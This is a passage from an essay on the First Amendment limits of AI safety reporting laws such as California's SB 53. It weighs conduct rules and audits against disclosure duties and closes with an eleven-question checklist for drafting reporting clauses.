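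ARI has a strong case on substance, because letting developers choose their terms, omit their forecasts and dispute the state's threshold would leave the public with even less than SB 53 provides. But most of what ARI wants concerns companies' conduct. A legislature could require minimum safeguards, order a company to fix a dangerous model, or empower an agency to respond to an emergency, all without making a developer publish an opinion. The legislature could therefore leave the wording of reports to developers and regulate their conduct more strictly.

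That trade is harder politically than constitutionally, as the veto of SB 1047 showed. ARI pointed to New York's RAISE Act, which then required reasonable safeguards and barred releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, but the state has since moved its law closer to California's. Conduct rules can also attract First Amendment claims if they affect what a model tells its users, as xAI's suit against Colorado shows.

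Verification raises a narrower speech question. An independent auditor could check a developer's claims and report to an agency. This would address much of ARI's criticism without the publication duty that Illinois added, but the public would have to trust the agency to act on the report. A legislature could instead require the company to publish only whether an audit took place, who conducted it and when.

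### A checklist for a clause

A drafter can put these questions to each reporting clause separately.

1. Can the developer comply without printing a word that the legislature chose? If not, move the word to the definitions, or attribute it to the state and be ready to defend it.
2. Could people who disagree about the danger of AI still agree on whether the answer is accurate? If not, make the answer optional or send it to the agency.
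3. Does the developer already have the information? If it would have to guess or collect it from strangers, narrow the duty.
4. Does the information help someone judge a product they can buy or use? If not, write down the other interest that the clause serves.
5. May the developer write "none", use another term or state its disagreement without risking a penalty? Put the answer in the text.
6. Would the clause cover a trivial incident? If so, add a measure of size, and check that the measure does not require a forecast of deaths.
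7. Would a company that tested less have less to report? If so, consider requiring the test itself.
8. Could the state publish the information on its own? If so, record why that would be too slow, too costly or too incomplete.
9. If the report is confidential, who may read it, and what will they do with it?
10. If a court struck out the clause, would the remaining duties still make sense?
11. What could an evasive developer leave out while obeying every word? Decide whether the public can afford to lose it.
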